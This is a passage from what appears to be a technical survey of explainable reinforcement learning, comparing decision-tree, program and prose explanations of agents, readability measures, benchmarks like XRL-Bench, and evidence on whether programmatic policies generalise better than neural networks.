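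With only two levels per feature, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions in CartPole, 75% in MountainCar and 41% in Lunar Lander, averaged over several settings. The Lunar Lander explanations were worded as clearly as the others, so a reader would have had no reason to trust them less. With five levels and adjusted thresholds, the match in MountainCar rose to 94%.

The rankings in the test also depended on the measure. In a simulation of mobile phone antennas, the network earned a total reward of 11.08. One set of rules matched 80% of its actions and earned 10.10, while another matched only 70% and earned 10.88, so the set that describes the network better is a worse replacement for it.

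This conversion works because the template gives each sentence one exact meaning. Terra and colleagues tried three language models in place of the template, but the models left out some of the information. Free prose would also be harder to test, because someone would first have to decide which rule a phrase such as "usually avoids danger" stands for. The test measures how well an explanation describes behaviour, not whether it gives the right reasons.

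### What grounding in a tree or program repairs

A tree path improves on recordings because it leaves the language model less to guess. In the search-and-rescue experiments, the path stopped GPT-4 from assuming that every agent was rescuing people, and the explanations contained fewer invented statements. The reader can also check the explanation against the path. If the text mentions rubble but no test on the path does, the language model added it.

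However, the path does not guarantee that the text is accurate, as the errors about the agents' goals show. It also cannot correct a tree that relies on different features than the network does, as could happen with the two heights in Pong.

Having the readable policy control the agent removes this second problem. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with INSIGHT, which learns a symbolic policy together with the part of the system that extracts objects from the screen. GPT-4 then explains the policy and its individual decisions in prose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested INSIGHT on nine Atari games. Because the symbolic policy chooses the actions, readers can check GPT-4's explanation directly against it. But the prose is mainly for people who find the symbolic policy hard to read, and they are the least able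 to make this check.

Trees and programs don't show an action's purpose, for example that a push to the right in CartPole lets the cart slow down later. A language model might correctly infer this purpose from its general knowledge of physics. An engineer could check the explanation by simulating the next few steps, as TalkToAgent does, to see whether the cart slows down.

Testing a claim about why an agent acted requires a different experiment. To test the explanation that a rescue agent is ignoring rubble, the engineer can add or remove rubble and query the policy again. If the action changes, the explanation is false, even if it fits the original recording well.

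## Where the methods were tested and what can be compared

The table lists sixteen methods from the earlier sections and what each one needs before it can start. "No" under value function means that the method doesn't need one in advance, although several of these methods train a critic while running.

| Method | Policy | Value function | Primitives | Language model | Form of explanation | Main test domains |
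|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurally Directed Program Search | Queries | No | Program sketch with PID controllers | No | Program | Car racing, classic control |
| VIPER | Queries | Yes, or action probabilities | Object positions in Pong | No | Decision tree | Pong, CartPole, Half Cheetah |
| INTERPRETER | Queries | Optional | Object positions in Atari | No | Tree written as Python | Atari, MuJoCo robots, maize fertilising |
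| ORCAID | Queries | No | None | No | Rules with linear formulas | Classic control, MuJoCo robots |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Recordings | Yes | None | No | Selected scenes | Ms. Pac-Man |
| PROPEL | Trains its own | No | Grammar and a simple hand-written controller | No | Program or tree | Car racing |
| π-PRL (Qiu and Zhu) | No | No | Generic "if–else" grammar, sometimes pretrained skills | No | Program | Simulated robots |
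| DiPRL | No | No | Generic "if–else" grammar | No | Program | Classic control, DoorKey, simulated robots |
| LEAPS | No | No | Karel language | No | Program | Karel |
| NUDGE | Queries, unless experts write the rules | No | Predicates, object detection | No | Weighted rules | Small object games, two Atari games |
| LICORICE | No | No | Labelled concepts | Optional, as labeller | Concepts | CartPole from images, gridworlds, Pong, Boxing |
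| Logic rules from traces | Recordings | No | Predicates | No | Rules | Road junction, warehouse, competitive game |
| LLM-guided search (LLM-GS) | No | No | Karel language | Writes the first programs | Program | Karel |
| MLES | No | No | A picture of each run | Writes the programs | Python program | Lunar Lander, Car Racing |
| Tree-to-prose method | Queries | No | Sentence templates | Writes the explanation | Prose | Search-and-rescue gridworld |
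| SySLLM | Recordings | No | Sentence templates | Writes the explanation | Prose | MiniGrid, Crafter |

The methods' requirements largely determine the domains they are tested in. Karel programs run only in environments that provide Karel's five perceptions, so LEAPS and LLM-GS, which both use the Karel language, share a domain. Generic "if–else" programs test weighted sums of numbers, which suits carts and robots whose states are already lists of named quantities. Predicates are used in worlds with many separate objects, such as keys, shelves or other cars. Both prose methods work in grid-based worlds, where a template can easily turn a state, such as a door being locked, into a sentence. HIGHLIGHTS needs a domain with a visual display that viewers can follow.

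A good result in one of these domains therefore depends partly on the method's vocabulary. LEAPS has not been tested on balancing a pole, and the Karel language it uses cannot describe one.

None of the sixteen methods in the table gives a language model the agent's Q-values, although the model could use them to identify which decisions mattered most. None searches for a Karel program that imitates a trained network, so we can't tell from the table whether a network's actions would help in Karel as much as they did on the racetrack. The methods that use predicates have not been applied to robots with continuous actions.

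### Tasks that share a name

At least five of the methods were tested on CartPole, but the versions differ. VIPER's agent also had to move the cart to the right, LICORICE's agent saw images, and the maximum score was 200 in some experiments and 500 in others. DiPRL and LICORICE use the MiniGrid task called DoorKey, while LLM-GS uses a different task of the same name, with markers. MLES scores Lunar Lander on its own scale.

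Even the threshold for calling a task solved differs between papers. Kohler and colleagues count the walking robot Walker2d as solved at a return of 2,000 and Pendulum at −400, while Ringer and Tokic use 1,500 and −200. Ringer and Tokic's large decision trees scored 1,815 on Walker2d and −207 on Pendulum, so they solved only Walker2d by Ringer and Tokic's thresholds and only Pendulum by Kohler and colleagues' thresholds.

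Comparisons are safer when one team ran the methods on the same task. Hu and colleagues did this for DiPRL, π-PRL and VIPER, and the SySLLM researchers showed people prose and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the same agents. LEAPS, hill climbing and LLM-GS use the same ten Karel tasks and almost the same programming language.

Results on the Aalborg racetrack can be roughly compared across papers. The program search's lap took 159 seconds in its own paper and a median of 163 seconds when Verma and colleagues compared it with PROPEL. The similar times are reassuring, but 40% of the program search's runs in the later comparison crashed, which lap times do not show.

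### Counting nodes and leaves

Researchers usually support the claim that a policy is readable by reporting its size, but they measure size differently. Bastani and colleagues count a tree's nodes, Ringer and Tokic count its leaves, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count numbers and conditions. A binary tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests and therefore 63 nodes, so its node count is nearly twice its leaf count.

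Kohler and colleagues object that a person working out one action reads only one path through the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs ten tests per decision, and a lopsided tree with 11 leaves can need just as many. So although the larger tree takes far longer to read in full, working out an action from it can take no longer.

A count also leaves out what the tests mean. INTERPRETER's clear comparison of two heights in Pong counts the same as its obscure test in Seaquest. Comparing different kinds of policy by their parameters is harder still, because there is no reason to think a network weight and a tree threshold take equal effort to understand.

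Some papers don't measure readability. *Scheduling That Speaks*, for example, argues that its programs are readable because a user can trace a few conditions, and leaves studies with people to future work.

### Processor time as a stand-in for human effort

Kohler and colleagues replace these counts with two measurements. They use the time a processor takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working through a decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

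Both depend heavily on how somebody wrote the code. A library can carry out hundreds of multiplications in one fast call, and a short line can load a huge stored policy. The researchers therefore "unfold" each policy, which means rewriting it in plain Python with every operation written out and performed in sequence. The full experiment worked as follows:

1. Take trained networks for 16 tasks from a public collection. Eight tasks are simple control problems, four are MuJoCo robots and four are Atari games with object positions as inputs.
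2. Copy each network into 15 types of smaller policy: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four small networks.
3. Repeat this with different imitation methods and amounts of data, which gives about 40,000 policies.
4. For each task, keep the policy of each class that earns the highest return, and unfold it.
5. Run it for another 100 episodes on the same processor, and record its return, time per step and size.

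Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts earlier studies where people's ratings changed with a model's size. After unfolding, trees were easier than networks when measured by processor time, but some networks did better than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size in bytes.

No class of policy balanced return and readability best in every environment. A small network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree did best on Pong, where policies above a certain complexity failed to solve the game. Fairly simple policies solved Pong and Half Cheetah, whose states have 20 and 17 features, but no copied policy solved Seaquest, whose states have 180.

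The researchers also trained a model to predict readability from facts about each task. The number of state features accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for processor time and 36% for size. CartPole has only four state features, so testing a method only on CartPole leaves out one of the main difficulties, a large number of features.

The experiment also compared ways to copy a network. DAgger beat plain imitation on simple control and MuJoCo tasks. On Atari, adding VIPER's weights gave the best results, which it did not do in the INTERPRETER experiments.

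As a further check, Kohler and colleagues timed a program that proves whether a network can ever choose certain actions in a given range of states, using 500 randomly generated questions per task. Proofs took longer for networks that scored worse on readability, as earlier theory predicted. The researchers left out trees because checking them requires different software, so the times would not have been comparable.

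#### Where a processor and a person differ

The evidence that these measurements track human effort is indirect, because Kohler and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies instead of running a new study with people. Some of those studies concerned classifiers for medicine or biology rather than agents that act over time.

The operations that take a processor longer are also not always the ones that take a person longer. A processor multiplies −30.83 by a velocity about as quickly as it checks whether the velocity exceeds 0.5, but a person needs much longer for the multiplication. Measuring size in bytes can even penalise a clearer program. Replacing f0 to f3 in the one-line CartPole program with names such as `pole_angle` and `cart_velocity` lengthens it from 68 characters to 117, yet most readers would prefer the longer version.

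Loops cause another problem because an unfolded loop that runs until the robot reaches a wall has a different length at each step, so the size of the program changes during an episode. Kohler and colleagues say the procedure needs further work to handle such programs. Until then, it does not properly cover the Karel programs of LEAPS and LLM-GS.

### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, use a language model as the reader instead. Their idea is that if a program is readable, someone should be able to describe it in ordinary language well enough for another person to rebuild it. GPT-4 plays all the parts:

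1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its language, and writes a high-level explanation without programming jargon.
2. A verifier checks the explanation for jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A reconstructor sees only the explanation and the language description, and writes five programs.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the closest of the five.

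For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) · Σ B(program, reconstruction)

where B runs from 0 for entirely different behaviour to 1 for identical behaviour. Kohler and colleagues describe this score as a measure of the language model's perplexity, but it actually compares what the two programs do.

Bashir and colleagues had no human ratings to check the score against, so they used deliberately unreadable programs instead. They first paired ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and calculating square roots, with prize-winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. The ordinary programs all scored 1 and the contest entries all scored 0. In the pair printed in the paper, the unreadable program is much shorter, so counting lines would have wrongly ranked it as more readable.

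They then added useless lines to policies for the strategy game MicroRTS, with more lines at the second level. The table shows the share of the original policy's actions that the reconstruction matched.

| Policies | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as expected, but the 0.732 at the second level is no better than the score of another program picked at random from the same 20, which matched 0.733 of the actions because most actions in the game are routine. By this measure, the explanation was no longer useful at that level. The MicroRTS test is also less convincing than the C test, since counting lines would have produced the same ranking.

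The score depends on the model's abilities. Bashir and colleagues note that GPT-4 may understand strategy games better than a beginner, and may struggle with a language that is new to it but familiar to the people using it. A newer model might rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise the score without making the code easier for people to understand. The researchers still regard user studies as the best test, and advise against training a system to maximise the score.

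### People who can follow a tree without understanding it

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied networks into trees and regression formulas. In a user study, they asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four situations, and recorded each person's accuracy, response time and trust in the tree.

The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none has a descriptive name. In one printed example, the reader compares F13 with 0.81, F7 with 1.97 and F11 with 20.08, and arrives at action 7. A reader can follow these steps correctly without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The study also used only one type of policy, so it cannot show whether a tree is easier to follow than a formula.

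ReShap also reports a case in which the copy with higher fidelity had the lower return. On Lunar Lander, a tree matched 78% of one network's actions but earned 46% of its return. Logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into action probabilities, matched 73% of the actions and earned 198% of the return. In two Atari games, one of the original agents chose the same action throughout, so every copy could match it regardless of the method used.

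*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* argues that results from user studies are too specific to their audience, and proposes measures that need no participants. These include the activation rate and feature coverage described earlier, and the differences in wording and meaning between two sets of rules. The measures are repeatable, but they can compare only policies already converted into logic.

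### A benchmark for one form of explanation

In 2022, Milani and colleagues called for two types of standard benchmark, with people taking part in both. One would compare explanations of the same form, such as trees with trees. The other would measure how well explanations of any form served a particular purpose.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of the first type, but without the people. It compares seven methods that score the importance of state features, in six environments that include CartPole, Lunar Lander and a commercial basketball game. It includes none of the sixteen methods in the table because it cannot score a tree, a clip or a paragraph.

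Four of its five measures test fidelity. Two set features to zero and check how often the agent still chooses the same action. The agent should change its action when important features are removed and keep it when unimportant ones are. The other two fidelity measures add a little noise and measure how much the network's output changes. The fifth measures stability, which is how much the scores change when the state changes slightly.

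The CartPole results for three of the methods depend heavily on the measure used. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature between a baseline and the actual state. TabularLIME fits a simple model around one decision. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, fits a large set of decision trees to the agent's actions and calculates Shapley values for those trees.

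| Method | Same action, important features set to zero (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features set to zero (higher is better) | Output change, noise in important features (higher is better) | Output change, noise in unimportant features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

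TabularSHAP scores best in the first two columns, yet noise in the features it ranks as unimportant changes the network's output more than noise in those it ranks as important. TabularLIME has the opposite problem. Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests, which they consider imprecise. Setting features to zero is also questionable, because in CartPole a zero means that the pole is upright or the cart is centred, so it doesn't hide the feature from the agent.

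The paper's most persuasive evidence comes from outside the benchmark. In the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, trained bots attacked twice before using a special skill, while experts attack once. TabularSHAP indicated that the bots skipped the skill because the game marked it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error, and after they fixed it, the bots learned the expert move.

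### Whether programs generalise better than networks

Several papers claim that programs handle situations not seen in training better than neural networks do. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examine the tests behind this claim and argue that the networks often failed because of their reward or inputs, not because they were networks.

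In car racing, they suspected that the programs survived new tracks by driving more slowly. The reward at each step is

β·V·cos θ − V·|sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. For a car pointing straight ahead, this simplifies to V·(β − |d|). If d is 1 at the edge of the track, then with β = 1 driving faster pays everywhere on the track. With β = 0.5, it pays only while the car is less than halfway to the edge.

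The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β = 0.5 and tested those that could complete their training track. The numbers in brackets show how many also finished the new track.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
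| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks show that a network can generalise on these tracks, but only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 Aalborg. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the program was faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1 and still finished both new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would crash too if the search could optimise them better for the training track, but they did not test this.

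#### The same perceptions for the network

In the earlier Karel comparisons, the main network received the whole grid instead of Karel's local perceptions. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network those local perceptions plus Karel's last action. The next table shows average returns on the small training grids and on 100×100 grids.

| Task | LEAPS | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with local perceptions |
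|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

With the same information, the network did at least as well as LEAPS on every task and grid size. The middle column is not a fair test of generalisation, because a larger grid changes the input size of the network in that column. Trivedi and colleagues therefore had to retrain it from scratch for StairClimber and Maze, so its zeros there reflect a failure to learn on the large grid rather than a failure to transfer a skill from the small one.

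Given these results, much of the credit belongs to the program's primitives rather than to the program itself. A person chose perceptions that stay the same size however large the world is, and a network benefits from that choice as much as a program does. A program may still be preferable because the network's decisions are harder to read, but that requires a separate argument, and Rajabpour and colleagues offer only their intuition that the programs are more interpretable.

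#### Tasks that might separate them

Results were mixed on a parking task in which a car had to leave a space between two other cars, with a narrower gap in the test than in training. The readable policy was a state machine, a small set of modes with a rule for switching between them. On average, the state machines succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while deep Q-networks fell from 86% to 18%. However, 2 of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

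Rajabpour and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places to visit. They built a maze with few walls, so that following a wall no longer works. The language model Qwen 2.5-Coder wrote a program that solved it on 20×20 and 100×100 grids. A network with memory scored about 0.1 on both.

This example is seriously flawed as a comparison. The program uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores nearer squares before more distant ones. As the paper acknowledges, the program assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares. A robot would have to walk. The language model had also almost certainly seen the algorithm in training. The result shows that a program can express the solution, but not that learning from reward would find it.

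### Common tests from 2026

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (September 2026) uses a single policy language for 14 games. A coding agent and an exhaustive program search both have to write their policies in that language, so differences between their results cannot come from the language. The benchmark compares ways of finding programs, but it cannot compare programs with other kinds of explanation, such as video clips.

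Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a test that could. A language model working as a coding agent receives a faulty reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, which it may use as often as its budget allows. It then tries to repair the agent. The score is

(return after repair − faulty return) / (healthy return − faulty return)

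with values limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a healthy agent earns 100 and the faulty one earns 20. If the repaired agent earns 76, the score is 0.7. If the coding agent reaches 60 without any explanation, its score is 0.5, so the method gets credit for only 0.2.

The planned methods include decision trees, programs, HIGHLIGHTS clips and reward decomposition, all measured on the same scale. One of the planned faults is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a grid with treasures. With this fault, a treasure worth 10 that lies two steps further away than a treasure worth 1 is worth only 0.9 to the agent, so the agent takes the nearer one. A decision tree might show that the agent heads for small treasures, but not why.

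Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results yet. The score would measure how useful an explanation is to a language model, which may read a long list of numbers more easily than a person does and get less from a video. They plan a small study with programmers to check this. They also expect repairs to be worse with at least one method than with no explanation, because the method would draw attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.
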